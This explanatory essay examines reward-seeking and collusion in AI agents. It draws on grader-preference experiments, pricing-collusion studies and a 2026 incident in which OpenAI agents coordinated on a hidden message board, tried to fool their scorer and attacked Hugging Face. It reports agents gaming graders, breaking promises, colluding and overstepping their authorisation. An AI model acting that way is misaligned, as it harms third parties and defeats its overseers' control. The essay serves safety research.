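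(rate of f when the grader wants f and leadership doesn't) − (rate of f when leadership wants f and the grader doesn't)

A positive result means the model tends to side with the grader. Changing only the model's belief about the grader wouldn't be enough, because the model might assume that users and developers want the same thing.

In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, although it couldn't finish the task without it. A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned from documents that the grader rewards finished tasks, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the rates were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late model already broke the promise close to 87% of the time before it learned from the documents, so the gap came mostly from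 its becoming more honest when it learned that the grader rewards honesty.

The team also tested harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, on 14 sets of tasks. On average, the models sided with the grader more as training went on, while their preferences between users, leadership and a fictional European law changed comparatively little. The trend was clear on short programming problems but mixed on some of the longer tasks.

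To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three other models, one to please the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified whom each model was trained to please, but on three of four sets of tasks, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. They attribute this to that model's training, which is plausible because the original model already favoured the grader.

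They then measured two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat for reward. The average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points for one and from 2 to 15 for the other. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the work, says this matches Redwood's view of how thoroughly each model had learned to cheat.

These results are strong evidence against assuming that a model trained on a score will have the objective its designers intended. They are weaker evidence about how far into the future the model's objectives extend. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it values the grader's approval for its own sake or seeks approval to avoid being changed, so that it can pursue another goal later. The 78-point gap could therefore come from a late version of o3 whose only objective was its present grade or from one with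 plans for after training.

The distinction matters for a reviewer that is meant to check other agents. If it values only the present grade, it will report flaws as long as it believes the grader rewards reports. If it wants the grade in order to achieve a later goal, it may stop reporting them once it believes the grader has no power over it. Researchers could distinguish the two cases by varying what a model believes about the grader's power while keeping its beliefs about what the grader rewards unchanged.

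## How far collusion in experiments depends on looking ahead

If Christiano is right, agents that care about the future should collude more than agents that don't. An agent that cares only about its present payoff should collude only in ways that don't depend on valuing future payoffs. Economists have tested something close to this with pricing programs, and researchers have more recently run similar experiments on language models. Pricing programs collude much more when they value future profits, although some very simple learners cooperate even when they don't. With language models, it is often hard to tell whether the agents are looking ahead.

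### Pricing programs that learned to punish

The best-known experiment, reported by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, predates today's language models. Q-learning programs set prices for two competing firms in a simulated market. In each period, both programs chose one of 15 prices, remembering only what each firm had charged in the period before. Each program estimated the long-run value of every price for every possible pair of previous prices. It usually charged the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tried one at random, less often as time went on. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 markets for each combination of settings, and nearly all continued until neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods. With typical settings this took about 850,000 periods.

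They measured the outcome by the profit gain:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A gain of 0% means that the firms earn what they would if they competed in a single period, and a gain of 100% means that they earn as much as a monopolist who owned both. With a discount factor δ of 0.95, the gain was between 70% and 90%, although the programs had no instructions to collude and could communicate only through prices.

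High profits alone wouldn't show that the programs had learned to collude, because the programs might just have failed to discover that a lower price would earn more. Calvano and colleagues therefore checked whether each program's final strategy was the best reply to the other's. In the setting they examined most closely, both programs were playing best replies in about half of the markets, and on average a program earned only 0.2% less than its best reply would have. The programs also punished price cuts. After one cut its price, the other cut its own for a while, and then both gradually returned to the high price. Patient agents in the repeated cookie game could use punishment in much the same way to keep each other colluding.

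When Calvano and colleagues lowered the discount factor, the profit gain fell smoothly, from over 80% to 16% at δ = 0.35. Even that 16% may overstate the collusion, because the competitive price wasn't among the 15 available, and rounding it up to the next one would give a gain of about 12%. A grim trigger could sustain the monopoly price in this market with a δ of about 0.4 or more, compared with 1/2 in the cookie game, but the gain began to fall well before δ reached 0.4. Below 0.35, the gain rose again slightly. Calvano and colleagues suspect this is because δ also affects how quickly a program replaces old information with new, and replacing it too quickly made the programs learn worse. Programs with no memory of past prices, which therefore couldn't punish anyone, made only small extra profits.

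These results support Christiano's claim about patience fairly directly, because the collusion mostly disappeared when the researchers lowered the agents' discount factor. But each agent was a table of 3,375 numbers that learned by trial and error. It couldn't read its rival's code or reason about what a similar agent would do, so the experiment couldn't test ways of colluding that don't require patience.

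### Cooperation without memory or threats

Calvano and colleagues mention an earlier result that fits the theory less well. In 2008, Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak studied Q-learning firms that chose how much to produce. Short-sighted firms with no memory restricted their output, which raises prices, even more than firms that could look ahead and punish. Calvano and colleagues suspected that the short-sighted firms had failed to learn the best strategy and weren't colluding in the economist's sense.

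Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, show how such a failure can keep two learners cooperating. In their main example, two agents each have $2 and can either keep it or invest it in a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor g between 1 and 2, and the agents split it equally, whoever paid in. With g = 1.8, the payoffs are as follows:

| | Other agent invests | Other agent keeps |
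|---|---:|---:|
| Invest | 3.60 | 1.80 |
| Keep | 3.80 | 2.00 |

Keeping the money earns 0.20 more whatever the other agent does, so this is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent has one estimate for investing and one for keeping, with no record of what the other agent has done. It chooses the action with the higher estimate 90% of the time and picks at random otherwise, so it tries the other action in about one round in 20. After each round, it moves the estimate for the chosen action 5% of the way towards the result and leaves the other estimate unchanged.

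Suppose that the agents care only about the present round and both begin by investing. The following cycle can then develop:

1. Both agents earn about 3.60 a round, and their estimates for investing settle near that value.
2. Now and then, an agent keeps its money as an experiment and earns 3.80. Its estimate for keeping rises a little each time, until it passes the estimate for investing.
3. The agent now keeps its money nearly every round. Its partner earns only 1.80 by investing, so the partner's estimate for investing falls and it soon starts keeping its money too.
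4. Both agents now earn 2.00. They are keeping their money in almost every round, so their estimates for keeping fall quickly. A single round takes an estimate of 3.60 down to 3.52.
5. The estimates for investing hardly change, because neither agent is trying it. They still mostly reflect the period when both invested. Investing looks better again, and both agents go back to it.

An estimate of 3.52 takes about seven successful experiments, or roughly 140 rounds, to get back above 3.60. The agents invest together for most of those rounds, and they stop preferring to keep after only a round or two in which both keep. Banchio and Mantegazza's formula for these settings gives a similar result, with investing as the preferred action about 99% of the time.

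They call this mechanism spontaneous coupling. The agents explore independently, but each one's payoff depends on what both do, so their errors become linked. Each agent judges investing by rounds in which the other also invested, and keeping largely by rounds in which the other also kept, so it never compares the two actions against the same behaviour by the other agent. Neither agent threatens the other or expects anything from it.

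For agents that start with the same estimates, and in an approximation where updates are small and frequent, Banchio and Mantegazza prove that lasting cooperation is possible only when the rate of random choice is below

1 − √((2 − g)/g)

For g = 1.8 this limit is about 0.67, and for g = 1.1 it is just under 0.1. The more the agents gain from investing together, the more experimentation it takes to break the cycle. The discount factor doesn't appear in the formula because an agent without memory adds the same expected future value to whichever action it has just taken, so giving future rewards more weight doesn't make it favor either action. Banchio and Mantegazza used a discount factor of 0.9 in their simulations, but the limit would be the same with a discount factor of 0.

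This is an exception to the idea that agents need to look ahead to cooperate, but it depends on the agents learning poorly. An agent earns 0.20 less in each round it invests than if it had kept, so its regret grows steadily. Christiano's guarantee for gradient descent on convex problems rules out such growth. Banchio and Mantegazza also find that the cycle disappears if an algorithm updates its estimates for all actions at the same speed, for instance because it learns what the other action would have earned. They show that an auction designer can prevent coupling by giving bidders enough of this information. Without it, bidding programs can learn to divide a set of search keywords between them, so that each wins its share cheaply.

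Even learners with poor feedback don't always become coupled. Calvano and colleagues' programs without memory ended up close to competitive prices. Those programs played a different game, with 15 actions, and experimented less over time. Either difference might explain the result. A designer who trains agents by trial and error should still check for coupling, because shortening the agents' horizon wouldn't remove it.

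### Language models as sellers

A language model can set prices without first playing hundreds of thousands of practice rounds. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices in the same kind of market for 300 periods. In each period, a copy saw the prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 periods, and the notes it had written for itself in the previous period. It then wrote new notes and set a price. The copies couldn't exchange messages, and their instructions didn't mention collusion or say that the competitor was an AI.

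Fish and colleagues told all the agents to maximise long-run profit, but used two versions of the prompt. In one, they added that the agents shouldn't do anything that would undermine profitability. In the other, they encouraged the agents to explore, including with risky or aggressive options, and reminded them that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales volume. They ran each version 21 times. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but prices were much higher with the prompt that stressed profitability, sometimes higher than a monopolist would charge. So a small change in wording considerably changed the degree of apparent collusion, although the horizon in the instructions stayed the same.

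Some of the behaviour resembled punishment. When a competitor's price had been 1 unit lower in the previous period, an agent's next price was on average about 0.10 lower with the profitability prompt and about 0.02 lower with the exploration prompt. These responses are mild compared with a grim trigger. They are also correlations in the recorded prices, so they don't show how an agent would respond to a deliberate price cut.

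To test whether fear of retaliation affected prices, Fish and colleagues went back to early points in the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent's next price rose by 0.039 on average, or about 5% of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered it by almost the same amount. The notes clearly affected prices, but this doesn't quite show that fear did, because all three price-war sentences also included advice to avoid cutting prices or undercutting. That advice could have raised the price without the warning.

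Fish and colleagues also tried to make the agents less patient by rewriting the exploration prompt to say that "profit received sooner is always preferred to profit received later". Over 12 runs, the average price was 1.685, against 1.689 with the original wording. The competitive price was about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92. The agents mentioned price wars in their notes more often than with the original prompt, and Fish and colleagues speculate that any mention of the future made the model focus more on it.

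This result supports only a limited conclusion, because the two experiments changed different things. Calvano and colleagues changed the discount factor in the learning rule, while Fish and colleagues changed a sentence in GPT-4's prompt. The new sentence is also compatible with a discount factor of 0.99, since even a very patient agent would rather have the same profit sooner, and the prompt still included the goal of profits "over many periods". Telling each agent to maximise this period's profit and ignore all later ones would have been a closer comparison.

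Newer models behave similarly. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the profitability prompt, and the average price was 1.79.

### Long horizons and long memories

Other experiments more directly vary what a model knows about how long a game will last. In a public goods game, each player decides how much to contribute to a shared pot that benefits everyone. In a 2026 study, language models from one family, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, played such a game. They cooperated more when they expected the game to continue indefinitely than when it had a fixed number of rounds, as theory predicts. But in the games with a fixed number of rounds, the models still contributed in the last round, when they had nothing left to gain from the others' goodwill.

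The models seemed to respond to the kind of game the prompt described, without reasoning backward from the last round. That reasoning undoes cooperation in the cookie game when both agents know which day is the last. Models of this size are weak by current standards, and a stronger one might well reason this way. The result is still a reason not to infer foresight just because cooperation increases with the stated horizon.

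In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) held the horizon fixed and varied how much of the past the agents could see. They tested seven open-weight models in four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, with two or three copies of the same model playing each other. The agents knew that each round had a 99% chance of leading to another, up to a limit of 500, and had instructions to aim for long-term reward. In a game like the repeated cookie game, that chance would be far more than enough to make cooperation worthwhile.

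Agents that saw no history mostly defected, and those that saw two rounds often cooperated, but longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1% of the time when it saw two past rounds and 20.6% when it saw 80. Liu and colleagues suggest that past defections keep prompting new ones while they remain in the history the agents see. When they replaced the real history with an equally long, invented record of cooperation, the agents cooperated much more, so the length of the text can't fully explain the decline.

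In the ten combinations where cooperation stayed above 95%, the models' written reasoning contained more language about the future. To test whether this mattered, Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning from a public goods game. After this training, its cooperation with 80 rounds of history rose by 15 to 79 percentage points across the four games, including three it hadn't trained on.

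This is some of the better evidence that looking ahead helps language models cooperate. But 98% of the training examples ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned a general habit of cooperating as well as how to reason about the future. Liu and colleagues selected the examples only for their reasoning, which they acknowledge reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. An additional set of examples in which reasoning about the future led to defection would have helped to separate the two.

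Cooperation is desirable in these games, but a designer whose agents are supposed to check each other wants to prevent it. The results don't support giving such agents long memories as a general safeguard, because a long history of cooperation encouraged more cooperation. Two agents that had already begun to cover for each other would have such a history.

### Two sellers that rely on the same model

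Fish and colleagues' sellers were copies of one model, as were the players in each of Liu and colleagues' games. Some of their coordination could therefore have come from the agents being alike, whether or not they looked ahead. When Fish and colleagues gave the two sellers different prompts, prices stayed above the competitive level, but both sellers still ran on GPT-4.

*LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) analyses this possibility mathematically. Two sellers take price recommendations from the same language model, which has some propensity to recommend high prices. The model's output fidelity measures how closely its recommendations follow that propensity. Developers periodically retrain the model, which changes this propensity.

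A toy example, simpler than their analysis, shows how retraining could favour high prices. Each seller earns 10 if both charge a high price and 6 if both charge a low one. If they differ, the cheaper seller earns 12 and the other earns 2. A low price is therefore always better for a seller, whatever its rival does. Now suppose that on any given day the shared model leans towards one of the two prices, and each copy independently follows that leaning with some probability. The average profits after each recommendation are then:

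| Days on which the model leans high | Chance that a copy follows the leaning | Profit after a high recommendation | Profit after a low recommendation |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 60% | 6.16 | 8.88 |
| 50% | 90% | 8.56 | 7.08 |
| 10% | 90% | 6.00 | 6.66 |

In the middle row, when one seller receives a high recommendation, there is an 82% chance that its rival does too. High recommendations therefore have better results on average, and retraining on those results would make them more common, even though neither copy looks ahead or reasons about the other. Retraining credits the high price with a benefit that came from the rival's similar choice, much as the Q-learning agents in Krueger and colleagues' experiment credited cooperation with the benefits of their previous action.

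Cao and Hu also find that the outcome depends on fidelity and the starting point. Below a critical level of fidelity, competitive pricing is the only long-run outcome. Above it, both competitive and collusive pricing are stable, and the model's initial preference determines which one the market reaches. In the collusive case, prices are high on average, but the model occasionally recommends a low one, which makes the collusion harder to recognise. If fidelity is perfect, the market ends in full collusion from any starting point between the two extremes.

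Developers may increase the risk without meaning to. They often configure a model to give consistent answers, which raises its fidelity. Because training is expensive, they may also retrain it rarely, using a larger batch of results each time. Larger batches average out the random fluctuations that might otherwise move a collusive market back towards competition. Cao and Hu show that once a market starts on the collusive side, the probability that it stays there approaches 1 as the batches grow.

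The analysis shows that likeness between sellers can be enough for collusion, but not how much of real sellers' behaviour it explains. The analysis also depends on both sellers' results feeding back into a shared model. Fish and colleagues' experiment had no such feedback, because OpenAI didn't train on their queries, so any effect of likeness there must have come from habits GPT-4 already had.

### Private channels between cooperating agents

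Agents that can talk to each other can coordinate more directly. Nakamura and colleagues tested whether agents would use a private channel against their group without being asked to. Their agents worked together on tasks such as assigning software jobs, scheduling meetings and moving patients between hospitals. They exchanged messages for several rounds and then made their choices once, so none could reward or punish another in a later round of the task. In some runs, two of the agents also had a channel that the others couldn't see.

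Nakamura and colleagues call it unprompted collusion when such a pair has ordinary cooperative instructions but behaves as though it also gave some weight to a goal of its own. To detect this in actions, they calculated how much each agent could have gained by choosing differently while the others' choices stayed the same. The pair had an advantage if its members missed out on less, on average, than the other agents. To detect it in messages, they had another language model read the conversation and score it for collusion from 0 to 5.

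When the pair had a private channel, its advantage was larger for 11 of 19 models, but the message score rose by at least one point for only two. When the researchers told the pair to maximise its own joint reward, both counts increased to 15.

The figure of 11 is weak evidence of a general tendency to collude. Any increase counted, however small. If the private channel had no effect and chance alone decided whether each model's advantage went up or down, 11 or more of 19 would go up about 32% of the time. Fifteen or more would go up only about 1% of the time, so the result with explicit instructions is much harder to attribute to chance. A private channel also gives two agents more opportunity to communicate, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate this effect from that of secrecy.

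They also found what they call collusion "on paper", in which agents plan to collude in their messages but often choose actions that don't achieve it. Agents may coordinate badly or lack the power to carry out the plan. In the hospital task, pairs that included the agent in charge of shared supplies usually got what they wanted. Pairs of only hospital department agents had fewer useful actions and often failed. In such cases, a designer would overestimate the harm by reading only the messages and might miss the attempt by looking only at the results.

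The gap between words and actions also affects how to interpret a set of simulated auctions from 2025. Three buyers and three sellers, all language models, traded for eight rounds with instructions to maximise their total profit over the session. They could message each other but were given no suggestions about what to say. Sellers frequently proposed minimum prices or arranged to take turns at winning. OpenAI's o3 model then read the record of each game and rated its illegality on a scale up to 10. The share of games rated 7 or higher ranged from 19% with one version of xAI's Grok 3 to 75% with Grok 4.

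Many of the messages are explicit enough to recognise as attempts to fix prices without a judge. The percentages are less reliable because they depend on what one model, o3, classed as illegal, and some of the games it judged were played by copies of itself. A high rating also doesn't show how much a plan raised prices. In Nakamura and colleagues' experiments, the judge's scores were slightly negatively correlated with the pair's advantage across models, so ranking models by how incriminating their messages are might give quite different results from ranking them by how effectively they collude.

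Agents may also be willing to collude without a strong instruction to win. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, models playing two games could accept a secret alliance that the offer openly described as unfair to the other players. Ten of 12 models accepted at least 98% of the time. When the researchers removed the instruction to maximise points and survival, all eight open-weight models gave the same answers as before, with seven of them accepting nearly every time. GPT-4.1 still accepted a private channel every time, but it accepted secret strategic hints only 14% of the time, down from 100%.

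Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused the private channel when the offer called it unfair and always accepted it when the description was neutral. The game and the benefits were the same in both cases, so a difference in time horizon can't easily explain the change. The model seems to have been responding to the wording, so its refusals wouldn't protect a system in which nothing labels the opportunity to collude as unfair.

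### Instructions and goals

A prompt that mentions the long run doesn't give a model a long-term goal of its own. When a merchant asks GPT-4 to maximise long-run profit, the long-term goal is the merchant's. If GPT-4 then keeps prices high, it may be acting exactly as an act-based agent would, by choosing each price because the merchant would approve of it.

The pricing experiments also differ from Christiano's argument in who is harmed. High prices harm customers and benefit the merchants who deployed the agents, whereas a program that reviews code and lets a bad change through harms the people who deployed it. Models might readily coordinate on behalf of their users but refuse to coordinate against them, or the reverse, and a pricing game can't distinguish these cases.

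High prices do not establish intent either. In these experiments, they could result from learned punishment, linked errors between two learners, a shared habit of recommending high numbers, or a sensible reading of an instruction to protect profits. Each cause would call for a different remedy. A shorter horizon should weaken punishment, better feedback should break up the linked errors, and using a different model for each seller should help against shared habits.

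To test Christiano's claim on language models, researchers would have to vary the time horizon of the training reward, as MONA's loan experiment did with a single agent taking two steps. They could train some copies of a model on each period's profit and others on total profit over 300 periods, then put both kinds in the same market with a prompt that doesn't mention a time horizon. Pairing each seller with a copy of itself in some runs and with an unrelated model in others would also show how much of the coordination came from the sellers' similarity.

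## The July 2026 incident in which separately tasked agents worked together

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate. Roughly 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Each agent had its own task, with its own score and a definite end. The incident is evidence that giving agents narrow, separate tasks isn't enough to stop them from working together.

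*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what the agents did and why. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt is Redwood Research's chief scientist. OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day, 26 August.

### Tasks that had no solution

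The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of cybersecurity skill. In each task, the agent must use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden string, called a flag. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in separate virtual computers and turned off some safeguards to measure their full ability. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released.

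The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks can't be solved with the named flaw. OpenAI found 198 of the 898 tasks that none of its models had ever solved. Those 198 make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other.

Late on 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task left a request for ideas where other agents could find it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on what had become a message board. By the end of 13 July, the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

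The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But some had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and the group came to believe that the scorer would also check whether an agent had used the intended flaw. Hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to fool this check, but OpenAI's version didn't include it, so an agent could have passed just by submitting its flag.

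The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this search. It spread quickly on 11 July, when more than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board joined in. Agents gained access to parts of the company's internal systems and some private data. Many of the runs ended abruptly early on 12 July, and Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents a week later.

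The group was organised, though not consistently. One agent sent about 10% of all the work assignments on the board while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. But agents also overwrote each other's work and ignored requests to pause. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some milestones that a single agent couldn't have, but it did not find a general way to fool the scorer during the period they studied.

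### Six days at OpenAI

Wijk and colleagues visited OpenAI three times, for six days in total, and focused on 7–13 July. They used the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. To test whether the transcripts were complete, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They found the exact action that produced 93 of the messages and a likely author for six more, so the transcripts are probably missing few of the agents involved.

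It is less certain that the investigators interpreted the transcripts correctly. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis. The investigators found that it made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They also couldn't rule out that it had misled them, since other copies of the model had taken part in the attack.

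OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report and limited how much of the agents' reasoning the report could quote. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. They had no access to the internal model, and their remit did not cover how its behaviour arose in training.

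### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol label the reasons expressed by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have more than one reason.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---:|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
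| General exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When limited to one main reason per agent, the model labelled about 60 agents as trying to understand or reach the scorer and about 30 as trying to find solutions or records. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. They didn't have time to check the labels carefully, and they note that the two reasons are often hard to separate. For example, a record of someone else's attempt might contain a solution and also show how the scorer had treated it.

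OpenAI's technical report puts more weight on stealing solutions. The investigators' explanation seems better, because many of the agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution and knew how to produce the flags. They thought they still needed a way to make the scorer accept the flags.

This is how reward-seekers would behave, but the agents were wrong about the reward. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) points out that their effort did not improve their scores.

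### Whether this was collusion

In one sense, the agents colluded. OpenAI kept them apart so that each score would measure what one agent could do alone, and they defeated that purpose by pooling their work.

But the agents that cooperated at the expense of OpenAI and Hugging Face had compatible goals, whereas Christiano's argument about collusion assumes conflicting ones. Unlike in his cookie game, no agent earned anything by stopping another, and one agent's success didn't lower anyone else's score. They all expected the same kind of scorer, and a general way to fool it would have helped every agent whose task was impossible.

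In all the transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person to what was going on, and none of them tried. That is a bad sign for any system that relies on agents to report each other. But these agents had no reward for reporting, so their silence is weak evidence of how a reviewer would act if it lost points for keeping quiet.

The agents didn't have immediate objectives either. Some ran for several days and took a very large number of actions towards a single final score, so an agent that cared only about its own run could post something useful in the morning and benefit from the replies in the afternoon. In one example OpenAI gives from training, an agent broke into a part of its environment that held the reference answer, copied the answer and received a reward, which reinforced the steps that had led to it. MONA is designed to avoid this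 kind of reinforcement.

The agents were also not choosing actions based on how much their users would approve of them. They often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task, and one noted that the user had authorised only "target server, not HF infra". An approval-directed agent that could predict its user's disapproval would have stopped.

The incident therefore doesn't contradict Christiano's claim about act-based agents. It does count against the looser idea that an agent with a small task and a clear stopping point will behave like an act-based agent. These agents had both, and they still treated the task as a reason to take control of other people's computers.

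### Agents that gave up their own runs

Compatible aims don't fully explain why the agents worked together. Agents that cared only about their own scores should have taken what they needed from the board and contributed only when they expected something back. Wijk and colleagues noticed no such free-riding. They found a few explicit trades, but most agents shared discoveries without asking for anything in return.

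Some agents even risked their own tasks to gather information for the group. The investigators saw several cases in which agents crashed or ended their own runs this way. One agent with little of its budget left volunteered for a test that others had warned might be irreversible, and its transcript ends just afterwards. Others arranged for information about the scorer to reach the board after they had submitted their work and would no longer be running, which one of them described as altruistic.

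The claim that agents sacrificed themselves for the group is partly true, but many of them thought they had little to lose. An agent that had already seen its flag believed that the scorer would disqualify it whatever it did next. Recruiters on the board sought out and pressured agents that were in this position or near the end of their budgets. One agent with a large remaining budget hesitated, then reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." The investigators couldn't determine how its experiment turned out. Another agent promised to run a risky test, then tried to put it off. It seems to have agreed after a second agent told it to honour its commitment, but the investigators couldn't confirm that it ran the test.

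The agent that first proposed sending back information about the scorer made the opposite choice. It had prepared an ambitious version of the experiment for the end of its run. Shortly before submitting, it removed the experiment because it estimated that the experiment might well ruin its result and would add little to what the group knew.

Suppose an agent thinks it has a 1% chance of passing, and that wrecking its run would raise the chances of 200 other agents by one percentage point each. It would give up 0.01 expected passes, and the others would gain 2 in total. It would therefore volunteer if it valued another agent's pass at more than 0.5% of its own. If it had a 50% chance of passing, it would have to value another agent's pass at more than 25% of its own. Most of the known sacrifices are closer to the first case, so they are evidence of some regard for other runs, but not of strong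 regard.

Even a weak regard for its copies' success would matter when a model is used in systems of agents that check each other. Christiano's argument about short-sighted agents assumes that each one gains nothing from another's later success. A model that wants its copies to do well in other runs has a beyond-episode goal, so a reviewer could have a reason to help a writer even if every agent were scored separately. Separate scoring would give less protection when the reviewer had less to lose. A reviewer that had already missed a serious flaw, and expected to fail because of it, would have little left to lose and would be in much the same position as the agents that volunteered.

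There is less evidence about whether the agents had goals for the distant future. The agents they helped were mostly running at the same time as they were, on tasks from the same test. Wijk and colleagues found many attempts to deceive the scorer and frequent attempts to bypass automated security checks, but only rare and weak signs that agents reasoned about how to avoid detection by people. An agent with a long-term plan of its own would have had good reason to worry about being detected by people, though the investigators could have missed such thoughts if the agent kept them out of its written reasoning.

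### The agent that refused

Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that declined to take part. It realised that another agent was probably behind some uploads to Hugging Face, and decided to stay away because they were malicious. It gave no reason connected with its own score.

Other agents may also have refused. The investigators report this as a case they found, not a full count, and some of their early searches for ethical reasoning covered only 10 to 30 transcripts. Some agents on the board that didn't join the attack may have been busy with other work rather than refusing.

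Other agents objected to particular actions. One avoided a step that could have disrupted Hugging Face's running systems, but kept using stolen access. Another asked the board for permission to email a researcher about some private data, and dropped the idea when a third agent objected that the email would be manipulative. More often, agents noticed the problem and carried on. One wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, but added, "However task impossible, peers doing it."

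The refusal had no visible effect on the attack, which didn't need every agent to take part. Drexler's condition that a single refusal makes collusion fail didn't hold for the board, so adding agents mostly gave the attack more help.

### Where the cooperation could have come from

Some of the helpfulness may have come from the agents' similarity rather than from a goal. Nearly all the agents in the attack were copies of one model. Wijk and colleagues often saw them understand very terse messages that seemed to lack the necessary context, and suggest that similar agents working on similar tasks may already share much of it. This would have made cooperation easier, but it doesn't explain why an agent would help others to its own detriment. An agent might have reasoned that its copies would help if it did, but in the published reasoning the agents mostly mention peers, fairness and the good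 of the collective. Similar agents also didn't always make the same choice, as the refusal shows, and GPT-5.6 Sol agents took part alongside those running on the internal model.

The agents may also have been role-playing as good team members. They adopted roles, deadlines and vetoes, and often took up work without considering whether it would help their own task. One reasoned that it should "obey collective". Language models learn from much human writing about teams, so a board full of colleagues' requests for help could prompt this behaviour even if the agents had no lasting concern for one another. Nobody has tested this explanation on these agents.

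OpenAI describes agents adopting goals from one another. In one case, an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, and another ordered it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline. An agent that treats such a message as an instruction resembles an act-based agent that has mistaken another agent's message for its user's. Its lack of a long-term goal would then offer no protection, because it would serve whoever wrote the message.

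There is more direct evidence that training encouraged the cooperation. OpenAI had trained the internal model to be persistent and to work with other agents through an official tool. From May onwards, agents in training also left each other notes in places OpenAI hadn't intended for communication. In one training run that contributed to the model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly steady, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. OpenAI believes that the behaviour spread from the official teamwork training and that later training reinforced it.

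Christiano's description of gradient descent suggests that reading notes and writing them need different explanations. An agent that reads a useful note gets a better score, so training reinforces looking for notes. The agent that wrote the note gains nothing from its reader's success, so scoring the agents separately wouldn't directly reinforce writing notes. The official teamwork training could explain why agents write them. If OpenAI scored those teams on their joint results, helping another agent would have raised the helper's own reward, and the model could have carried the habit over to runs where helping no longer raised its reward.

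This seems the most likely main cause, although the evidence is OpenAI's analysis of its own training, which the outside investigators didn't check. The behaviour also depended heavily on the setting. In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI found that using the software and instructions from its public coding product could cut the tendency to break into outside systems during ExploitGym to less than 1% of its earlier level. That fits a habit brought out by particular conditions better than a fixed goal, but the tests measured break-ins, not willingness to help other agents. A developer could stop the break-ins and still have a reviewer that helps the agents it is supposed to check.
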